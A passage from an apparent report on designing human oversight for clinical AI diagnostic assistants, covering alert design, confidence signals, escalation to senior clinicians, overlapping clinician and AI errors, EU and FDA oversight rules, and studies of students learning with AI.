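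Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration, lists a scoring scheme with up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and one point for each plausible diagnosis or correct finding. A few more physicians changing their leading diagnosis could therefore account for much of the difference.

The traffic light probably worked better in this trial than it would on a ward. The researchers introduced the errors deliberately, so the models that rated the advice had a good chance of spotting them. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own is more likely to be one that other models would also make. GPT-5.1 was also, in effect, rating recommendations from a model in its own family.

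Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three ratings are 95%, 95% and 70%, the average is 87% and the light is orange, even though one rating is much lower than the others. If the third rating were 40%, the average would be 77% and the light would be red. A hospital worried about rare, dangerous diagnoses could show the lowest rating as well as the average, or flag any case where one model's rating differs sharply from the others.

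An assistant that uses colour for both alerts and confidence signals needs to make the two easy to tell apart. Red means the clinician may be wrong in AI Consult, but it means the assistant may be wrong in Qazi's trial. A resident who confuses the two could reject a correct warning about dissection because they think the red box means the assistant is unsure.

### Whether explanations help

In an early experiment, explaining an AI's predictions to clinicians did not significantly reduce the harm from its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with an AI's predictions. Deliberately biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI,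 accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since a highlighted area on an image is a much poorer explanation than an LLM's written reasons.

The effect of written explanations depends on the reader. In a dermatology study in *Nature Medicine*, LLM explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Primary care physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. In a radiology vignette experiment, explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis also helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

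An explanation is useful to someone who can check it. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree. A lay person who doesn't know what counts as irregular can only judge whether the explanation sounds good, and an LLM's explanation can sound good even when it is wrong. Inexperienced clinicians fall somewhere between the two, and are probably closer to lay people when they have never seen the condition.

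Citations have a similar weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM that cited sources, and rated whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time (51.0 to 78.4%), even though they had to consider the sources. When they had been wrong and the LLM was right, they failed to adopt its answer about a third of the time.

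The most useful explanation for a trainee cites findings they can check on the patient. A resident who reads "Blood pressure 168 in the right arm and 132 in the left, nurse, 14:05" can measure it again, whereas three paragraphs on the causes of chest pain give them nothing to check. The explanation should also list the findings that count against the assistant's diagnosis, because almost every case has some.

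### When to interrupt, and how often

Penda first considered checking the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each field lets the clinician change course in time, but it can also produce an alert about something the clinician was about to enter. In one early version, dismissing a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished note, which could produce a new red alert, and so on.

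Rare diseases make unnecessary alerts hard to avoid. About one in 980 emergency visits for non-traumatic chest pain turns out to be a dissection, in the American data that Goodacre and colleagues cite. Suppose that an alert catches 95% of dissections and also appears for 10% of the other patients. Among 980 patients, it would give

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alerts

979 × 0.10 = 98 false alerts

Only about one alert in 100 would be for a real dissection. A resident who had dismissed the first 50 would have little reason to read the next one carefully.

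The question about tearing pain and blood pressure in both arms fits better on the ordinary intake form, where it interrupts nobody. The assistant can save the red alert for patients whose findings suggest a dissection, or for when someone orders a blood thinner before those findings are recorded. The second kind of alert is easier to justify even if it proves unnecessary, because measuring the other arm takes less than a minute and the drug could be dangerous in a dissection.

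Penda's experience gives some idea of how many alerts clinicians will tolerate. In the 2025 study, the share of AI-group visits with a red result on the first check of at least one part of the record fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. At those rates, a clinician who sees 30 patients in a shift would be interrupted for 10 to 14 of them. Clinicians commented on only one in eight responses and rated most of those as helpful, though some mentioned alert fatigue. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

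Shadow mode is an inexpensive way to choose the alert threshold. The hospital can run the alerts for a few weeks without showing them to clinicians, then ask two senior clinicians to read 200 of them and decide which would have been worth an interruption. If they reject half, the hospital can change the threshold before clinicians learn to ignore the alerts. The senior clinicians should also read some notes that produced no alert, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more mistakes.

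False alerts can waste time and cause errors. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a review of LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites research in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall.

### Whether dismissing an alert needs a reason

Clinicians using AI Consult must click to acknowledge a red alert. A stricter design requires a reason for rejecting the alert. *Rationale and protocol for a cluster randomized pragmatic clinical trial* describes such a prompt in the care of cancer patients who smoke. A clinician who declines to refer the patient for help with quitting has to choose a reason from a checklist or type one.

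Requiring clinicians to give a reason when they don't follow an alert may make them think again, and their answers help the hospital tell a bad alert from good advice that somebody ignored. In the Penda trial, a panel had to work out afterwards whether 805 decisions to disregard some or all of the advice made sense. A recorded reason such as "drug not in stock" would have settled some of them.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason when they reject an alert makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Some will accept bad advice to save typing, and others will type a full stop instead of a reason. In the Penda review, safe advice outnumbered unsafe advice by 918 to 42. If this requirement made clinicians more likely to follow both kinds equally, they would follow about 22 more pieces of safe advice for each additional unsafe one. That looks worthwhile for Penda, unless unsafe advice does much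 more harm than safe advice does good. A hospital whose alerts are less accurate, or whose clinicians already accept too much advice, would do worse.

The requirement is easiest to defend for red alerts about a step that is hard to undo, such as giving a blood thinner. The choices should be short and should make it as quick to reject the advice as to accept it:

- I checked the patient and the finding is absent.
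- The test or treatment isn't available.
- The alert misread the record.
- A senior clinician has made this decision.

The first option should ask for the finding itself, such as the pressure in the left arm, because otherwise the resident can choose it without checking. (Whether a dismissed alert should also bring in a senior clinician is part of deciding when to escalate.)

Hospitals should be careful about rewarding clinicians for having few unresolved alerts. Penda's rankings evidently got people to pay attention, but a clinician can also clear an alert by changing only the note. Typing "no radiation to the back" without asking the patient would turn some red alerts green. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy an LLM, which could explain why the benefit of AI Consult was mostly larger when LLMs rated the notes instead of physicians.

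### Where the confidence figure comes from

If the assistant displays a confidence percentage, the hospital has to know what it measures. The model's own confidence estimate is the easiest to obtain, but Geduk and colleagues found that it can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among several models, as in Qazi's trial, is probably better. Agreement among repeated answers from one model is cheaper to run, but it mostly measures consistency, so a model that repeats the clinician's mistake every time would get a perfect score.

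Accuracy on standard medical tests is a more reliable starting point because the answers have been checked, but it can still be far too high for a particular patient. In Auger and Scott's simulation, GPT-5.2 was 97.5% accurate with complete histories, but its accuracy fell for several dangerous conditions when most of the history was missing. A resident who sees "97% accurate" beside a diagnosis based on only eight findings may therefore be more confident than the evidence justifies.

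A hospital can produce a better confidence signal from its own test cases. It can group them by complaint and by how complete the note was, then show the assistant's accuracy for the current patient's group and the number of cases in that group. If the assistant got 34 of 40 chest pain cases right, its accuracy is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. Showing "34 of 40 similar cases" makes that uncertainty clearer than showing 85% alone.

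The software shouldn't show a percentage when essential findings are missing. Three models that read the resident's first note might all rate a heart attack as very likely, but their agreement wouldn't make up for the missing blood pressure reading from the left arm. A line under the diagnosis could read "Not recorded: how the pain began, blood pressure in the left arm", with a button that opens those two fields.

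## Deciding which cases a senior clinician must see

Alerts and confidence signals leave the decision with the clinician who may have made the mistake, while escalation sends the case to a more senior clinician before anyone acts on it. Senior clinicians don't have time to see every patient, so a hospital has to choose which cases they see. Cases where the clinician and the assistant disagree are an obvious choice, but escalating only those would miss errors that both make.

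### When both are wrong

Suppose a clinician misses the diagnosis in 20% of cases and an assistant misses it in 15%. If their errors are independent, both miss it in

0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

of cases. Now suppose that the assistant misses 40% of the cases the clinician gets wrong. Both then miss

0.20 × 0.40 = 8%

| Per 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 73 |
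| Only the clinician wrong | 17 | 12 |
| Only the assistant wrong | 12 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |

The assistant is 85% accurate in both columns. As a check on this clinician it is much worse in the second, where it has the right answer for 12 of the clinician's 20 errors instead of 17. (Two wrong answers can still differ from each other, and comparing them would then show that something is amiss. The 8% is therefore the most that can go unnoticed.)

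Clinicians and AI are likely to make some of the same mistakes because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite an old software engineering experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests of each version, the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. They also cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI too. An LLM may also share clinicians' mistakes because it learned much of its medicine from text that people wrote.

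### Measuring the overlap

In their October 2026 paper, Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting an assistant. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without help, the assistant answers from the same information, and evaluators score both against a confirmed diagnosis. Each case then falls into one of the four rows above.

Amoei and colleagues give a worked example with 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician therefore makes 95 errors and the model 75. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), but the actual number is about twice that. They suggest rejecting an assistant if the shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases where an error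 could cause serious harm.

A limit of 1.2 is probably too strict. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, compared with 88 if their errors were independent. A hospital that rejected the model over those eight cases would lose a check that could reveal 84% of its clinicians' errors. The limit would also exclude many pairs whose errors are truly independent. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would meet it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

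A hospital could set its limit on a simpler figure, the share of the clinician's errors that the assistant also makes. Here the assistant makes 15 of the clinician's 95 errors, or 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 24%. A thousand cases are enough for a useful estimate of this share but too few to assess rare disasters, because an outcome that affects 1% of patients would appear about ten times.

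The audit shows only what the assistant could catch. Clinicians may ignore it when it is right, so Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the assistant. Their framework is still a proposal, and they know of no hospital that has published this four-way breakdown for its own cases.

### Triggers for escalation

Disagreement shouldn't be the only trigger, because it fails whenever the two make the same mistake. Other triggers can cover some of that gap:

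| Trigger | What the software looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between sealed answers | A dangerous condition on only one list, or plans that differ in an important way | Errors that both make |
| Low confidence | The clinician's own doubt, or an assistant whose answer changes between runs | Confident mistakes |
| A dangerous condition not ruled out | Findings that are missing or that point to the condition | False findings that look complete |
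| A high-risk next step | A drug, procedure or discharge that is hard to undo | Harm from doing nothing |
| A first case of its kind for that clinician | No confirmed case in the clinician's past work | Cases that resemble something familiar |

Comparing treatment plans as well as diagnoses is worthwhile. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research on second opinions between doctors in which the treatment plan sometimes changed more often than the diagnosis. For example, two clinicians can agree that a patient is having a heart attack but disagree about whether it is safe to give a blood thinner yet.

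Low confidence is a weaker trigger for senior review, because it misses cases where the clinician or the model is confidently wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which using a model's confidence to decide which medical questions to pass up a chain did not improve cost-efficiency.

The third and fourth triggers work even if the clinician and the assistant agree completely. In the dissection case, both sealed lists may put heart attack first if the resident leaves out the tearing pain and the left-arm blood pressure. But without those findings, nobody has ruled out dissection, and the resident wants to give a blood thinner. Ordinary software can detect both facts without querying the model.

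Software can miss a clinician's first case of a condition if it counts only past cases of the suspected diagnosis. This resident has never seen a dissection but may have seen ten heart attacks, so a count of heart attacks would show nothing unusual. The software should instead check the clinician's experience with every dangerous condition on either list. Even then, the trigger fails if neither list includes dissection.

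A dismissed red alert can also trigger senior review, but only for a step that is hard to undo. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, officers so often did not fully follow red-alert advice that seniors could not have reviewed every such case.

### Two hundred consultations

Suppose a hospital's clinicians see 200 patients and get 20 of the diagnoses wrong. The hospital sends every disagreement to a senior. One assistant answers from the findings alone, and the other sees the clinician's answer first:

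| | Sealed assistant | Assistant that saw the clinician's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses flagged, out of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Right diagnoses flagged, out of 180 | 27 | 9 |
| Cases for the senior | 41 | 17 |
| Share of those cases with an error | 14 / 41 = 34% | 8 / 17 = 47% |
| Errors missed | 6 | 12 |

The second assistant misses twice as many errors as the first, but seniors would probably prefer it because it sends them fewer cases and nearly half of those contain a real mistake. It tends to agree with the clinician whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so it raises fewer false alarms but also misses more errors.

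A hospital that judges its escalation system by how often referrals turn out to be justified would therefore choose the worse assistant. The missed errors don't appear in that figure because no senior sees them. To find them, seniors have to check some of the unflagged cases too.

With the sealed assistant, senior clinicians review 24 more cases and find six more errors, or four reviews per extra error. If cases were picked at random, they would need ten reviews to find one error.

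The same arithmetic helps in deciding whether to add a trigger. After the sealed assistant has flagged 41 cases, 159 remain, six of them wrong. Suppose the rule on dangerous conditions catches three of the six and also flags 15 of the 153 correct diagnoses. Senior clinicians would then review 18 more cases to catch three more errors, or six reviews per error. That is more work per error than before, but still little if one of the three patients has a dissection.

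These figures assume that the senior recognises each error. If seniors correct only 80% of the errors they review, they will fix about 11 of the sealed assistant's 14 flagged errors.

### Systems that learn when to defer

Researchers have also trained software to choose which cases a person should see, a method called learning to defer. A second model decides whether to use the AI's answer or pass each case to a human. One such system, CoDoC, bases this choice on the AI's confidence in its reading of a medical image. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms, in what it called a hypothetical setting. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a similar system for staging liver scarring cut the number of CT scans needing a radiologist by 73.7 to 92.0%.

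Most tests of this idea simulate the human readers, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the software had a third option, to pass the case to a radiologist along with the AI's reading, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with radiologists reading 38.2% of cases.

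A rule that used only the type of finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, matched the best result of 97.5% accuracy without using the X-ray itself. The gain seems to have come from knowing who was generally better at each finding, which a hospital could record in a table after an audit. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into one, so the result may not hold for individual doctors. Accuracy also counts every finding equally, so it is a poor measure of how often the system missed a dangerous one.

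Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard has proposed another division of labour, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI help worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice did harm.

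All of these systems decide whether any human needs to review a case, and they work with images and a fixed set of answers. A hospital with an LLM assistant already has a clinician on every case and must decide when to add a second. The research is still useful for understanding the handover, where deferral can change people's behaviour in ways that simulations don't capture.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, or any combination of them. Clinicians first worked without AI. Half then saw all of its predictions, while the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to mislead them. These are the results for the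 predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. When the AI showed no prediction for pneumonia, clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, although they had ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction didn't mean this. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and 2 points higher among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would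 sometimes hide the wrong ones, so it could do worse.

An escalation message that reads only "the assistant is unsure" could have the same effect. A more specific message such as "Dissection not ruled out: blood pressure in left arm missing" is less likely to be misread.

### Senior review before the patient gets an answer

A stricter arrangement has a senior approve every diagnosis and plan before it reaches the patient. The review can be asynchronous, so the senior doesn't have to follow the consultation live. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of Google's AMIE.

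AMIE interviewed the patient by text chat, and a separate program checked each of its replies to keep it from giving a diagnosis or personal medical advice. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A senior physician saw the transcript, note and message side by side, could edit the note and message, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

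Patient actors played 60 scenarios three times each, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The same restrictions applied to all three interviewers. Twenty physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reviewed the results without knowing which interviewer had produced them.

| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
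|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, with senior review | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Senior approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Senior's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The last row is based on the share of scenarios that edits did not improve. The seniors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. In 43.3% of AMIE's cases, independent physicians also judged that the seniors had not edited the patient message appropriately.

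The early-career physicians are closest to the inexperienced clinicians that escalation is meant to help. Senior review improved their diagnoses in 12 scenarios, but the leading diagnosis was still wrong in 28. The seniors worked from text and couldn't question or examine the patient. If the junior hadn't asked about tearing pain, a senior could notice the omission in the transcript but had no way to find out whether the patient had it.

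These results are limited evidence of how capable either juniors or seniors are. Interviewing someone by text without discussing a diagnosis is an unusual task for a doctor, and Vedadi and colleagues gave the seniors no special training. Raters may also have disagreed with reasonable edits. All the researchers work for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study.

Live supervision is safer and much more expensive. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 real patients before urgent care appointments in Boston. A physician watched every chat and was to stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the chat, or asked to end it, or if the chat could lead to clinical harm. No chat had to be stopped, which puts the upper end of the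 95% range for the true rate of stops at roughly 3%. AMIE could still have made errors that didn't require a stop, because the supervisor spoke with the patient separately afterwards to correct any mistakes.

At the Boston clinic, residents had to agree their final plan with an attending physician (the senior doctor in charge), but only the resident received the transcript and AMIE's list of diagnoses. Residents could report to several attendings unpredictably, so there was no simple way to know which attending to send them to. An attending might therefore have heard only the resident's summary of what the patient and the AI had said.

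### What the senior should see first

A summary that begins "heart attack, clinician and assistant agree" can lead the senior to anchor on that diagnosis. If the assistant was only repeating the resident's guess, the senior may end up accepting that guess too. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, and a senior who has already read both answers is no longer independent.

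The screen should therefore open with the findings: the patient's own words, the measurements with their source and time, and a list of what nobody has recorded. For the man with the dissection, the first lines would be "Chest pain, sudden, tearing, through to the back" and the two blood pressures. The senior clinician then takes a few seconds to name a leading diagnosis and anything that must be ruled out before seeing the two sealed lists.

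The lists should stay separate, because an LLM asked to merge them may drop the correct answer. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) found this outside medicine, in a test of models that combined their own judgement of an industrial fault with that of a specialist tool. When the tool was right and the model's own judgement was wrong, the combined answer was wrong in 140 of 295 cases (47.5%).

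An AI assistant should show its reasons last, because they can persuade clinicians even when they are wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 review, describes a system that gives the human the main reasons for and against a diagnosis when it hands over an uncertain case, but the review doesn't settle when to show them.

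Speed matters more than the senior's independent judgment if the patient could die within the hour, so a warning such as "possible dissection, blood thinner about to be given" should appear at the top, even though it will influence that judgment. The senior should go to the bedside to check any finding that would change the treatment. Physicians whom Vedadi and colleagues interviewed said they would always want to check certain warning symptoms and examination findings themselves.

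### When seniors are short of time or absent

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had in an earlier study, and the physicians found the editing mentally demanding. If a consultation takes 15 minutes and a review takes nine, reviewing all 200 consultations in the earlier example would take 30 hours. Reviewing only the 41 cases the sealed assistant flagged would take just over six hours, and adding the rule on dangerous conditions would bring the total to nearly nine hours.

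If the hospital has only four hours of senior clinicians' time, they can review about 27 cases. The hospital should rank cases by how much harm a delay could do, because in order of arrival a patient with a dissection could wait behind one with a rash. Raising the level of disagreement that triggers a review would shorten the queue, but the hospital should first check which errors the reviewers would no longer catch.

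The rule also has to specify what happens when no senior clinician answers. For a patient with a possible dissection, the resident could withhold the blood thinner and request the scan after a set number of minutes without a reply. Otherwise, the resident would have to use their own judgement on a decision they needed help with.

Some clinics, including many of Penda's, have no senior clinician but can still arrange remote advice. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India who have only several weeks of training. If the chatbot can't answer a question, the question goes to a group of nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. A vote can suppress a correct minority view, so a clinic using this approach should tell the clinician about any dangerous condition that even one adviser raises.

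Remote advice takes time and depends on the same incomplete description the assistant had. A clinic that can't reach a senior clinician or do the necessary scan needs a list of findings that require transfer to hospital, whatever the assistant suggests. For chest pain, the list would include sudden tearing pain and a marked difference in blood pressure between the arms.

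## Deciding who may use the assistant and how to train them

A hospital that is short of senior clinicians relies more on whoever uses the assistant, so it has to decide who may use the assistant and what they need to learn first. European and American rules both assume that the reviewer can judge the assistant's output, but neither requires anyone to test whether a particular clinician can.

### What the law assumes about the reviewer

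Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires a hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

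The Act doesn't define how competent someone must be to review a diagnosis. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set a clear standard for effective oversight, or for how well overseers must understand a system's limits. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for diagnosis, so a first-year resident could be the only reviewer.

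Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both:

| Kind of system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need outside assessment before sale | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

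Most diagnostic assistants that count as medical devices will fall in the second row. The same law weakened a training duty that already applies. Hospitals must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 where medical device law protects patients equally well. The Commission can't limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals must still choose competent reviewers.

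In the United States, by contrast, some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a medical device, so its maker doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The fourth is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

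The full text, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that the maker meet this criterion by naming the intended users, explaining which inputs the software needs and how to obtain them, and describing how it was validated. The output should also point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. In an example about treating kidney failure, the FDA expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the advice.

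Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Decisions about chest pain in an emergency department probably would count, and the FDA would then regulate an assistant intended for them as a device. The guidance isn't binding, and it applies to the maker's product, not the hospital's choice of users.

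#### Whether an inexperienced clinician qualifies

The resident in the dissection case has the authority to reject the assistant's advice and can read the guideline it cites. But the note omits the findings that contradict a diagnosis of heart attack, so it fits the heart attack guideline. The resident could carefully review the basis for the recommendation and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

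Under the European rule, the answer depends on what "competence" covers. A short course might be enough if it means knowing how to use the software. If it means recognising a wrong answer, this resident is probably competent to review advice about asthma but not about a dissection. The second reading fits the purpose of oversight better, though regulators may accept the first. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, as 20 hours of AI training didn't stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in Qazi's first trial.

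### What students learned from working with AI

There is some evidence that AI can help novices gain competence. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran two experiments with 576 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. The students had no experience of reading scans. After an hour's lecture on lung disease, they attended a 25-minute workshop covering ten cases and then judged whether the nodules on 30 CT scans were cancerous.

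The AI was an image-reading system, not an LLM. It outlined the nodule, listed features such as its size and density, and estimated the probability of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers confirmed the cancers with surgical samples and the harmless nodules with three years of follow-up.

The first experiment randomly assigned 336 students to four groups. One group saw the AI's information in the workshop, one while judging the scans, one both times and one never.

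| | No AI | AI in the workshop only | AI during the scans only | AI both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans judged correctly | 68% | 71% | 75% | 81% |
| Cancers missed, out of 15 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| False alarms, out of 15 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures. Students who had the AI only during the scans were more accurate than those without it, but they missed more cancers. All of their improvement came from raising fewer false alarms, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice this.

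Students who had also seen the AI in the workshop used it better. They rejected 16% of its correct verdicts, compared with 23% for students who first saw it during the scans. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts, although the AI was wrong on only five scans. Even the best group scored slightly below the AI's 83%.

The scores of students who had AI during the scans measure how well they worked with it, not what they learned. Only the workshop group's scores show what students learned, because they worked unaided after the workshop. They scored 3 points higher than the group that never saw the AI (95% confidence interval 0 to 6).

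The second experiment, with 240 other students, tested learning more directly. Everyone judged the last 15 scans without AI:

| What the students had beforehand | Correct on the last 15 scans |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78% |
| Only the AI's outlines and probabilities, in the workshop | 82% |
| Full AI information during the first 15 scans | 88% |

Practising on fifteen scans with the AI improved students' later unaided accuracy by 10 points (6 to 14), and they also missed fewer cancers. So practising with an AI can teach a skill that students still have when they work without it.

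The experiment didn't follow the students for weeks or months, so how long it lasts beyond that is unknown. The comparison group practised on the first 15 scans without seeing the AI's answers, which were mostly correct. If a third group had been given the confirmed diagnosis after each scan, it might have learned as much as the group with AI, or more. The experiment therefore supports practice with AI over practice without it, but not over practice with a good teacher or an answer key.

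#### Whether they made the same mistakes

A second opinion is less useful if everyone trained with the same AI makes the same errors. He and colleagues measured this by drawing random groups of three students and taking each group's majority verdict on each scan. The last column gives the accuracy the groups would have reached if their members' errors had been independent.

| | One student | Majority of three | If errors were independent |
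|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no AI | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| AI in the workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| AI during the scans only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| AI both times | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| Experiment 2: no AI | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| Outlines and probabilities in the workshop | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| AI for the first 15 scans | 88% | 93% | 96% |

In the first experiment, students who consulted the same AI shared fewer mistakes than students who worked without it. Pooling three opinions gained 8 points for students with the AI and 2 for those without it, probably because the AI corrected a mistake many students shared, which was calling harmless nodules cancer. The majority made this mistake on 42% of the harmless nodules without the AI and on 13% with it during the scans. Workshop training alone improved individuals slightly but left their errors at least as similar as before.

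The second experiment is harder to interpret. Among students who had practised with the AI, the majority was wrong 7% of the time, compared with the 4% expected if their errors had been independent. Among students who hadn't, the figures were 18% and 13%. He and colleagues take the smaller gap, 3 points rather than 5, as a sign of more varied errors. But the students who had practised with the AI also had fewer errors left to share. Their majority was wrong 1.75 times as often as expected, compared with 1.4 times for the other students. By that measure, the remaining errors were no more varied, though patients would still be much better off with the group that had practised with the AI.

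The experiments compare students with one another. For a resident who will work with an assistant, it matters more whether training with it makes the resident's unaided errors resemble the assistant's. If it does, the assistant is less likely to catch that resident's errors. A hospital could test for this by comparing the resident's unaided errors with the assistant's before and after training.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

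Students can also learn an AI's errors. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from simulated tissue samples. Each sample was a grid of dark and light cells, and the students learned to base the diagnosis on which colour was more common. Half of them then classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about 50 and wrong about the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Afterwards, both groups classified 25 new samples without advice.

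| | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 40/60 samples, with advice available to the AI group | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on new 40/60 samples, without advice | 26% | 1% |
| Evenly split samples classified as the AI had classified the 40/60 ones | 76% | 39% |

The students kept making most of the errors after the AI's advice stopped, and also made them on samples the AI had never shown them, even though they could see the colours and knew the rule. Those who made the most errors also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

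The task was artificial, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right. They may have assumed that the AI had information about the disease that the colour rule left out, which would be reasonable for an unfamiliar condition. The average error rate of 26% could also hide large differences between students. It would have been the same if 11 of the 43 had adopted the AI's rule completely and the rest had ignored it.

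The AI was right about 83% of the time in both Vicente's experiment and He's, so overall accuracy can't explain why He's AI mostly helped students and Vicente's harmed them. Two differences probably matter more. Vicente's students made few mistakes on their own, so they had little to gain, whereas He's unaided students misjudged about a third of the scans. Vicente's AI also made the same error on every sample of one type, which gave students a false rule to learn. An assistant that always ranks dissection too low in patients with sweating and chest pain could teach residents to do the same, even if it is right about nearly all other patients.

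### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

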